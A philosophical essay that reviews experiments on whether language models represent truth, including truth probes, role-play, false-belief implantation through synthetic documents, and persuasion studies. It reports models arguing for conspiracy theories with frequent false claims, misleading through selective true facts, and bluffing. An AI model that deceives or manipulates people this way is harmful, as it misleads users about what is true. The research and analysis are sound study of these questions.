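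The researchers found two parts of the model that control its answer. The first, the value slot, holds a color. Copying it from a text about another color changes the model's answer to that color. A slot located with questions about belief had 87% to 95% of its usual effect on questions about reality, and the result was similar in the other direction, so the slot does not mark a color as believed or real. The second, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects which color to report. When the researchers copied the belief router's state from a text about a different object, the model always switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it to be, and never gave the color from the other text.

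Removing the routers showed that the models normally rely on them. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

These results are much stronger evidence of use than anyone has found for a general truth direction. In one Qwen model, a probe could also read a signal that the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on. The probe, placed at the color word, identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the slot that controlled the answer did not reflect this difference.

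The researchers also used stories that never state the belief, so that a model could not succeed by skipping whatever follows "believes". For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights changed its answer about Carol's belief in 99% of cases. Three models with 3 billion weights could not do this task reliably.

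The mechanism separates what a character believes from what is true in the story. It doesn't show that the model separates either of these from what is true in the real world, because the cups are imaginary and the story determines what counts as real. The researchers take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs.

### Playing a part

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether playing a character changes a model's truth signal as well as what it says. The researchers had Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted. One of the claims for Darwin was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."

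Prompting made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed what the probes detected. The researchers then fine-tuned some models on 300 answers written in character. They put others through Open Character Training, a longer procedure in which a model also learns from descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they trained a third group on bad medical advice, which can produce emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow harmful examples becomes malicious in general.

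They measured the truth signal on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, and then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift of false claims toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
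|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others because its shift was measured on claims that deny or defend historical atrocities, while its percentages cover a wider range of statements.

The model trained on answers in character behaved like an actor. It would assert that the aether exists and then back down when challenged, often without dropping the character. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because the model defended 65% of the character's true beliefs. The character would presumably have been equally sure of its true and false beliefs, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, though the true claims may also have been more familiar.

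Open Character Training made Llama's acting harder to distinguish from belief. The trained model stood by most of the character's false claims, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Yet the truth signal moved only an eighth of the way from false to true. Either the model was still acting, but more persistently, or the probe missed part of the change.

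The probe scores predicted to some extent whether the model would defend a claim. The model trained on in-character answers defended about 7% of the claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This is consistent with the model using the signal, but a claim's plausibility could raise both its score and the chance that the model defends it.

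Role-play can also change the signal. Lampinen and colleagues found that long role-playing conversations could reverse a truth probe's classifications of statements about the topic of conversation. A short prompt specifies who is speaking, whereas a long conversation also supplies many statements that are true within the story. The signal may depend less on what the speaker believes than on what has been established as true in the text.

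### False claims in prompts and in training

*Believe It or Not* supports this interpretation. The study tested Llama 3.3 with 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers either trained the model on artificial documents that took a claim for granted or put the most convincing prompt they could find before the questions. Both methods led the model to use the claims, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the claim, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually kept it and argued back.

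Truth probes scored most of the claims as true whether the claims came from a prompt or from training, even though the prompted model would often abandon a claim under pressure. This makes sense if the probes were detecting what was true according to the text. The role-playing prompts may have had so little effect on the signal because they described a person, whereas the prompts here argued for a claim.

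Even training did not always produce a consistent belief. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated it. If believing a claim means using it, the model believed this one when solving problems but not when checking for errors.

The researchers also looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. In a smaller Llama model, they found one that separated most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended. The difference may have come partly from the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A model could therefore represent an implanted claim differently from a true one without disbelieving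 it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief more directly by translating activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counting how often "false", "wrong" and similar words came up. These words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada, than when it contained no claim. The original model sometimes went along with such claims but nearly always mentioned that they came from the prompt.

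Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many false claims, with each document introduced by a tag that stated its claim. On simple questions about new claims placed in the tag, the share of answers that treated the claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training claims. The trained model also used words like "false" no more often for these claims than for true ones.

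The original model seems to have registered that a claim was false in the world while processing a text that presented it as true. The original model would not normally have written answers that took the claim for granted, so the researchers had it process the trained model's answers. Words like "wrong" might have been a reaction to those answers, but the researchers found similar results when the model read only the prompt.

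### Competing answers

A model that reads a false claim may represent both the false answer and the right one before it chooses. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured this competition in Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and a small Qwen model. For example, they told a model that according to Encyclopedia Britannica the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned, they translated its activations into text and calculated

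lead of Paris = D(Paris) − D(New York),

where D is the share of the activations they examined from which they could recover that answer. Across 300 factual questions of this kind, the median lead of the right answer was:

| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
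| False claim from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning New York had a small effect, but claiming that it was the capital had a much larger one, especially with a reputable source. The researchers also strengthened the losing answer by adding activations that encoded it. This shifted the gap between the two answers in the losing answer's favor in 67% to 85% of cases, whether or not the model's final choice changed. Random changes would do so about half the time.

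So the models use these states, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a state that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. A model might have "New York" in its activations because it is about to reject that answer. We would expect the effect of the source in a system that tries to work out what is true, but also in one that had only learned to repeat encyclopedias.

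The models also had limited access to these states. After seeing examples, Gemma and Llama correctly classified an answer's presence in their own activations as low, medium or high 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This ability is a small step toward that of Davidson's surprised man, who has a thought about his own earlier belief. However, the models reported how strongly an answer was present, not whether it was true.

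### Telling a model to be accurate

The most practical evidence that models use the distinction comes from asking them to stick to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

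Three of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was not told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it was about as persuasive for the theories as against them. That instruction removed most of the false claims and about two-thirds of the effect of arguing for a theory, but it made little difference to arguments against one.

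Even if the model was only obeying the word "accurate", obeying an instruction can require understanding it. Someone who follows the instruction "Bring me the red ones" has to recognize which ones are red. Costello and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o which claims were false, so it had to sort the true claims from the false ones itself.

The model could have done this without judging each claim. Joshi and colleagues propose that a model groups writers by how truthful they are. If so, the word "accurate" might just make it imitate careful writers, who say fewer false things. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the model on a subject where careful-sounding sources are wrong and the model has enough evidence to work that out.

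The conversations in which the instruction to be accurate changed the model's position are harder to explain as imitation. GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. The model seems to have let the facts count against the conclusion it had been told to defend, which is part of what it means for truth to govern assertion, but it did so only after being instructed to be accurate.

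In the other 85%, GPT-4o argued for the theory largely with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. It apparently applied "accurate" to each claim and not to the impression the claims gave together. A model that has a concept of truth could still do this, just as a lawyer can mislead a jury without saying anything false. If anything, misleading people this way takes a better grasp of truth than making things up. But the result does show that a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones doesn't determine how it will use that ability, which is one reason people accuse language models of being indifferent to truth.

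In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for the theory when told to, and 41% to 89% of their claims in its favor were false. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Just 3.6% of its claims were false, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

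GPT-5.2 wasn't following an instruction to be accurate, because nobody had given it one. But OpenAI may have trained it to avoid promoting conspiracy theories, whether they are true or not. The fact-checker rated only 2% of the theories true, so the experiment can't show whether the model was guided by truth or avoided conspiracy theories in general. A better test would ask it to argue that a real conspiracy took place, such as the Watergate cover-up. The model would agree if it was guided by truth and refuse if it was avoiding the topic.

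## Whether it makes sense to attribute a concept of truth to a language model

When told to be accurate, GPT-4o sorted true claims from false ones, at least roughly. Some philosophers think no such result could show that a language model has a concept of truth. They argue that a model can't check its words against the world, that its words mean nothing, that it represents nothing that could be true, or that it is indifferent to truth.

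### Checking words against the world

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan imagines that Alice asks Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob could look at a map or ask someone else, and he would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong. The chatbot runs on a bare language model, meaning a trained network without tools or senses, and can do neither. Shanahan's argument is roughly this:

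1. To have beliefs in the full sense, a system must be able to update them on evidence from the world.
2. A bare language model can't do this, because it only predicts which words are likely to come next.
3. So a bare language model has no beliefs in the full sense.

In a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, Shanahan adds that such a model has "no notion of truth or falsehood". He accepts that it contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

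Levinstein and Herrmann object, much as Millière and Buckner do, that training a model to predict words doesn't determine what it learns in order to predict them. An investor may care only about profit, but she will probably need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Levinstein and Herrmann think it is largely an empirical question whether a network likewise tracks truth, because accurate beliefs don't help in every situation. Researchers have since found signals in models' activations that track fairly well whether a statement is true, which makes it hard to defend Shanahan's claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

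Levinstein and Herrmann admit that this still leaves the worry that a model has no picture of the world for its sentences to fit or fail to fit. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a capable system can form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks never received the states, but their activations encoded how probable each state was, given the sequence so far. The process was much simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a network can learn about something it never observes directly.

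The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody has a belief unless they are able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. This seems to count against language models, because although they learn about the world in training, their weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can adapt within a conversation. For example, if a user says that the bakery has moved to Mill Street, a chatbot can use the new address for the rest of that conversation, but it won't remember it in a new one. They suggest that a model could therefore have beliefs that last only as long as a conversation.

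Taking a user's word for something is a weak check, however. Shanahan accepts that the word "belief" becomes less misleading when a system can consult outside sources and correct itself, and many current systems can. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, states that its program handles empty lists. It tests the program on an empty list, the program crashes, and the agent corrects both the program and the statement. The error message reaches the model as text, but its content depends on what the program did. Correcting a statement in this way is very close to the ability that Shanahan said was missing.

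He gives two reasons for remaining cautious. First, a model that says "dog" when shown a picture of a dog may be responding to the kennel in the background, so its words may not be connected to the right thing. Researchers can test for that by removing the kennel. Second, people learn language while living in a world they share with other speakers, and even a robot controlled by a language model has not learned it that way. But this second reason is about how a system acquired its abilities, and it would take a separate argument to show that two systems equally able to check and correct their claims could differ in whether they have a concept of truth just because they learned to speak differently.

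### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument that would make accuracy impossible even for a model with tools:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions about what to communicate.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the words that language models produce mean nothing.

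Meaningless words can't be true or false. If the argument works, no chatbot has ever written a true sentence, or a false one.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a speaker called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helps to determine what she said, even when listeners have a more natural interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intentions can be unconscious, and it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat".

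They deny that models have such intentions partly on the grounds that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the list that enters the first layer. In later layers, the list for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. That doesn't show that models have intentions, but it removes an important reason for thinking they can't.

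Other philosophers reject the premise that meaning requires the producer's intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and who knows nothing else about Peano. She still says something false about Peano when she repeats the claim, because she got his name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The man isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark.

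A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original does, so machines seem able to produce meaningful text without intending anything. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore the idea that a model's text gets its meaning from human text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistics. If a community wrote exactly the texts we do but meant something else by them, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same sentences.

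This objection proves too much, because a photocopier would also produce the same page whichever community had written the book, and the copy would still mean what its original meant. A machine can therefore pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. Lederman and Mahowald point out a different weakness in the comparison. If a model introduces a new name, the name can't get its meaning from earlier human use, so either it means nothing or the model did more than copy.

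Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They think readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, as they might if an ant's trail formed an English sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly proposes that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction. Even so, readers have to distinguish words that would be true if a person had written them from words that would be false, and researchers can ask whether the model draws this distinction too. Accepting this view would change how we describe the experiments, but their results would be just as puzzling.

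It also concerns what a model writes, not directly what it thinks. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Her sentences may or may not mean anything when she says them, but she certainly has beliefs.

### Whether a model represents propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, does make a claim about what happens inside a model. He wants to explain hallucinations, the false claims that models make fluently and with apparent confidence:

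1. Truth can constrain what a system says only if the system can represent truth.
2. To represent truth, a system must represent propositions, because propositions are what is true or false.
3. Language models don't represent propositions.
4. So truth can't constrain what language models say.

The third premise depends on Mácha's demanding definition of a proposition. He requires a separate unit that has a truth value, that engineers can change without disturbing other units, and that training or a reliable database links to a fact. Language models don't have such units. For instance, correcting a model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

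Mácha concedes, however, that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. He is therefore objecting to how models store propositions, but his argument works only if models don't represent them at all. A map of Europe represents that Prague is east of Paris without a separate mark for that fact, and moving Prague on the map would change many other facts it shows. Mácha could answer that those facts are connected, whereas the capital of Namibia has nothing to do with the capital of Russia. That is a good reason to worry about how reliably models store propositions, but a model can still represent a proposition that it stores unreliably.

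Mácha also disputes David Chalmers's view that language models could have beliefs. Chalmers holds this view partly because post-training rewards true answers. Mácha replies that the middle layers, where Chalmers expects to find propositions, are formed in post-training and are therefore unstable. Mácha seems to be wrong about when these layers form, since text prediction trains every layer. Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth signal growing in Pythia while it was still learning to predict text.

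Mácha's last argument against Chalmers is that language models hallucinate too much for us to assume they are mostly right and consistent, as Davidson thinks we must assume of any speaker. But the newest models that Suzgun and colleagues tested usually distinguished true statements from false ones. Davidson also allows for errors as long as they stand out against a background of agreement. A chatbot's invented court case, for example, is surprising because so much else it writes about the law is correct.

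### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it makes the right impression. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the distinction to ChatGPT:

1. Speech produced without concern for its truth is bullshit.
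2. ChatGPT's design aims at convincing text, without concern for whether the text is true.
3. So what ChatGPT produces is bullshit, even when it happens to be true.

The second premise fits text prediction better than post-training, which often rewards accuracy. Whether it holds also depends on what "concern" means. The investor who cares only about profit isn't concerned with truth for its own sake, but her decisions depend on what she thinks is true. GPT-4o's claims likewise depended on truth to some extent once its instructions called for accuracy.

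Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that ChatGPT lacks a concept of truth. Human bullshitters have the concept, and Mácha points out that they could speak truthfully if they wished. He thinks a model can't disregard truth in this sense because it has no concept of truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater avoid the difficulty by distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. A parrot could produce soft bullshit, so producing it doesn't show whether a speaker has the concept. Hard bullshit would require a model to have more of a mind, which is the opposite of what a skeptic wants to prove.

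A speaker who is indifferent to the truth may still be able to tell true from false. The activations of Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, for example, still reflected which claims were bluffs.

### What theories of representation and action require

To make a positive case, Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. Their evidence is mostly about things like colors, places and board games, but we can ask the same questions about truth:

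| Condition on an internal state | Evidence from other subjects | Evidence about truth |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes can read the locations of cities and the dates of events from activations | Probes can usually separate true statements from false ones |
| It affects what the system does | Altering a square in Othello-GPT's activations changes its moves | Steering along truth directions has small effects on answers |
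| It takes part in something like reasoning | A small network first memorized sums, then learned a general method of addition | Shifting a premise toward falsity lowers the probe's scores for statements that follow from it |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | After examples of reds only, GPT-3 could match the names of blues to numerical color codes | In middle layers, "not" reverses the signal, at least in short sentences |
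| Some process selected it for what it does | Training keeps weights that reduce errors | Tracking truth can reduce errors in predicting text |

The evidence about truth is weakest for the second condition, that the state affects what the system does. Even a state that met all five conditions might only be the model's way of accepting statements, which falls short of a concept of truth. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss beliefs and desires, not the concept of truth. They mention the possibility that a system has beliefs only if it tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to decide what to write, but say they have no full answer.

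Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models act as belief requires. Coding agents make plans, carry them out over many steps, and change them when something fails, and it seems natural to explain this in terms of beliefs and desires. But a user sets the agent's goal, the agent normally starts each session without memories of the last one, and its behavior may come from a mix of competing tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem may be instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to say what the model believed.

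### Attributing beliefs because it works

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. He calls this strategy the intentional stance.

An obvious objection is that this makes everything a believer. A lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that the stance gains us nothing here, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move. It gains us a great deal with people. Suppose we hear Mrs. Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who made the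 same prediction only by calculating the movements of every particle would miss a real pattern, which is that the car would still have arrived if the caller had taken another road or bought the wine in another shop.

To apply this to truth, we can suppose that a model has the concept and see whether that helps us predict what it does. We would expect a model told to be accurate to drop its false claims, and GPT-4o dropped most of them. We would also expect a model that knows the capital of Spain not to answer "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital, but models often do. Yoon and colleagues' account of competing associations predicts these errors better. So by Dennett's standard, attributing the concept is justified for some of what models do but not for the rest. He accepts results like this because he thinks that when a person is confused enough, there is no fact about exactly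 what she believes.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that views of this kind attribute mental states to artificial systems too freely. Dennett grants beliefs to a thermostat, but he considers them minimal. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to temperature. Dennett then imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states makes sense.

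Some philosophers think that a model means "and" by the word "and" if it uses the word according to the rules of logic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical gate can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. The best reply is again that the pattern is not enough in isolation, but a language model's use of "and" is connected with its use of thousands of other words. A model without tools or senses still lacks the other half of Dennett's account, the many connections between the device and its surroundings.

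### What would count as evidence

If the question were meaningless, nothing could count for or against an answer. In fact, each theory of the concept tells us what to look for:

| Theory | Would count for the attribution | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The model finds evidence against its own claim, calls the claim false, and drops what it had concluded from it | It changes its answer whenever a user objects, with or without evidence |
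| Horwich | It learns that Oscar's remarks are all true and that he praised eels, and concludes that eels are good | It can recite the disquotation pattern but often misses such conclusions |
| Functional accounts | One internal state follows truth across subjects, and altering it changes the model's inferences and corrections | Separate cues do the work for each subject, or altering the state changes nothing |
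| Dummett | It treats falsity as a reason to withdraw a claim, even one that pleased the user | It stands by false claims that earn approval |
| Dennett | Supposing that it has the concept improves predictions of what it will do | Simpler habits, such as word association, predict its behavior just as well |

So it makes clear enough sense to attribute a concept of truth to a language model once we choose a theory of what having that concept involves. People often argue about the attribution without choosing one. This is a problem because a model might meet the conditions of Horwich's account but not those of a functional account.

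Some of these arguments are only about words. Suppose two friends agree about which pieces of music Tom can play at sight, and how slowly, but one says he can read music and the other says he can't. If they also agree about how he will do with any new piece, they disagree only about what to call his ability. But if only one of them expects him to manage a particular new piece, they disagree about a fact. We can check a dispute about language models in the same way, by describing the model's abilities without the phrase "concept of truth" and seeing whether any disagreement remains.

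People who agree about all the published results often still disagree about facts. They may expect different things from a model on an unfamiliar subject, or disagree about whether one mechanism or many produced the results. If they agree about all of that too, but one of them still won't say the model has a concept because it has never shared a life with other speakers, the remaining disagreement may be about language. Shanahan seems to recognize this. He says that when he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about how the system works, without assuming that there is some deep fact to discover.

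Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets the dispute aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs. We could speak of a quasi-concept of truth in the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. Whether they must depends on what the difference is supposed to be. Someone who thinks real concepts require consciousness is making a further factual claim, which none of the experiments on truth test. If someone can't name any difference, there may be nothing left to decide. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that our existing concepts give no definite answer,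 in which case we might do better to design new ones.

### Which thing is "the model"?

"The model" can refer to the network, to the assistant character it plays, or to a single conversation. The network consists of weights that stay the same while thousands of people use them. Developers give the character a name and a typical manner in post-training. A conversation begins with a user's first message and contains particular claims and corrections.

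Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his example of an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world keep track of its contents, but it makes sense to speak of a single cart. Similarly, different machines may produce successive replies in one conversation.

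The choice of believer affects what counts as an inconsistency. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a medicine is safe and tells another that it isn't. If the believer is the network, it has contradicted itself, but if each conversation is a separate believer, two believers have disagreed, as two doctors might. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest treating conversations as separate believers as one answer to the problem of instability. However, each believer would then exist only briefly, and the proposal doesn't help with a model that contradicts itself within one conversation.

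Some tests for a concept of truth apply to a network, and others apply to a conversation. Researchers find truth directions by comparing a network's activations across many texts, so those directions are properties of the network. Testing whether a model withdraws a claim requires a conversation, because the model must have made the claim earlier. Shanahan's doubts are about bare networks, while Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to conversations, so they disagree less than they seem to. A network that never checks claims itself could be part of a conversation in which a system with tools checks many claims.

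People can also confuse a network with the characters it plays. When Llama played Darwin, the character believed in the aether, but the network's truth signal for that claim hardly changed. The question of whether "the model" believed in the aether therefore has no single answer. The assistant is also a character, but *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that a chatbot responds to what each user says, whereas Frodo can't respond to his readers. This difference is a reason to doubt that the assistant only appears to understand truth, as a character in a novel might. A novelist can write that a detective saw through a lie without explaining how. But if a user gives the assistant a new lie to examine, the network has to find the flaw before the character can point it out.

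## Whether the same account fits human beings

If a language model has a concept of truth, the concept arose from arithmetic on numbers that have nothing to do with truth individually. Many people find this hard to believe, although their own concept of truth depends on cells that know nothing of truth either. According to the parity argument, anyone who uses a standard to deny machines a concept must apply the same standard to people. When the standard is about parts, the argument runs like this:

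1. No neuron has a concept of truth.
2. People have a concept of truth.
3. People think with brains, and brains consist of neurons and other cells that lack the concept.
4. So a concept of truth can arise in a whole whose parts all lack it.
5. So we can't rule out that a language model has a concept of truth just because its parts lack one.

A dualist, who believes that thinking takes place in an immaterial mind, would reject the third premise. Someone else might accept all three premises and still deny that models have the concept, on the separate ground that concepts require consciousness and only living cells can produce it. Denying the second premise would imply a standard that nobody meets, which couldn't distinguish people from machines.

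The parity argument shows that a whole need not be like its parts, so a language model could have a concept of truth even if none of its parts does. But no single part of an airplane or a bicycle can fly, and only the airplane can fly as a whole. The argument gives us no reason to think that a language model is like the airplane. It also leaves open whether a model with a concept of truth would have acquired it in anything like the way people do. To compare them, we need to know how the concept develops in people and how well people use it.

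### How children come to treat claims as false

Mascaro and Morin quote an observer's record of a 21-month-old who pointed to a cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and added "Beer no!" The joke depends on the word not fitting the drink. In their second year, children also begin to contradict adults who call things by the wrong names. In *Right and righteous*, Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013) tested 104 children aged two to five and found that even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. As children learned to label them "truth" and "lie", they also came to judge the true ones good and the false ones bad. In a second experiment, 128 children aged three to five understood how true and false statements relate to words such as "lie", "mistake" and "wrong", but showed little awareness that the difference between a lie and a mistake depends on what the speaker knows.

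Accepting and rejecting statements is only sorting. A child who says "No, milk" when an adult calls the drink beer may be thinking about the drink and not about what the adult said. The coin game, in which a child looks for a hidden coin after hearing a puppet's claim and the experimenter's comment on it, is a better test, because she has to work out the answer from what she hears. Mascaro and Morin ran six studies of this kind with 140 children. In the four that they report in most detail, where guessing would be right half the time, the main results were:

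| Age | What the experimenter said | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The coin is not in the red box | 11 of 13 children |
| 2 | What the puppet says is not true | 3 of 13 children |
| 3 | What the puppet says is not true | 23 of 32 children |
| 3 | The puppet says this but is mistaken | 86% |
| 3 | The puppet believes this but is mistaken | 75% |
| 4 | The elephant thinks the frog is mistaken, and the elephant is right | 81% |
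| 4 | The elephant thinks the frog is mistaken, but the elephant is mistaken | 73% |
| 5 | The elephant thinks the frog is mistaken, and the elephant is right | 87% |
| 5 | The elephant thinks the frog is mistaken, but the elephant is mistaken | 96% |

The two-year-olds could use "not", but 10 of the 13 followed the puppet after the experimenter had said that its claim was not true. With so few children, that result could be due to chance. The difference between the two tasks probably isn't due to chance, since eight children passed only the task with "not" and none passed only the other. Mascaro and Morin suggest that two-year-olds may not understand the word "true" yet. Even their success with "not" required little reasoning. A child could succeed by ruling out the red box, while still thinking there was only a one-half chance that the coin was in the other.

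Most three-year-olds could draw a conclusion from "not true". Had they ignored the puppet, they would have chosen at random. When the experimenter said that the claim was true, 16 of 17 chose the puppet's box, so they weren't simply avoiding it. Replacing "not true" with "mistaken" meant that children couldn't succeed by avoiding any box they had heard mentioned with "not". The results were similar in the last two studies, where the puppets never touched a box, so the children hadn't taken "mistaken" to mean that the puppet had failed to reach the coin.

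These three-year-olds did badly on the standard tests of understanding false beliefs. In one test, a child finds that a candy box contains pencils and has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect. In one study, 5 of the 32 children passed this test, and in another, the children answered such tests correctly 22% of the time. Mascaro and Morin think the coin game is easier partly because the child has no knowledge of her own to set aside. They also point out that the standard tests don't require anyone to judge a belief false. To predict that Maxi will look for chocolate in the cupboard, we only need to know that he believes it is there, whether or not he is right. A language model could likewise predict what characters will do without treating any of their beliefs as mistaken.

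The studies with the frog and the elephant tested double denial. The frog believes that the coin is in the red box, the elephant thinks that the frog is mistaken, and the experimenter says that the elephant is mistaken. The denials come from different speakers, which makes it harder to succeed by canceling two identical phrases. However, a child could succeed by dismissing the elephant and going along with the frog, without working out that a false denial makes the original belief true. So the evidence that four-year-olds can think about claims about claims is weaker than the earlier evidence that three-year-olds can infer a denial.

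More contrived double negatives can confuse much older children. Mascaro and Morin cite research in which children up to the age of ten often took them for simple negatives. One example was a denial that a red doll did not knock over a green one. Nobody concludes from this that nine-year-olds have no concept of falsity. A language model's failure on stacked negatives should not count heavily against it either, at least when people would hardly ever use such sentences.

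### Trust as an explanation for children's mistakes

Three-year-olds who can treat a claim as false often fail to do so. Some continue to trust a person who has misled them up to ten times in a row. When they have to repeat a false statement, they tend to change it into a true one. In the studies with the mistaken puppets, three-year-olds remembered which box the puppet had touched 92% of the time, but remembered what it had said or believed only 67%.

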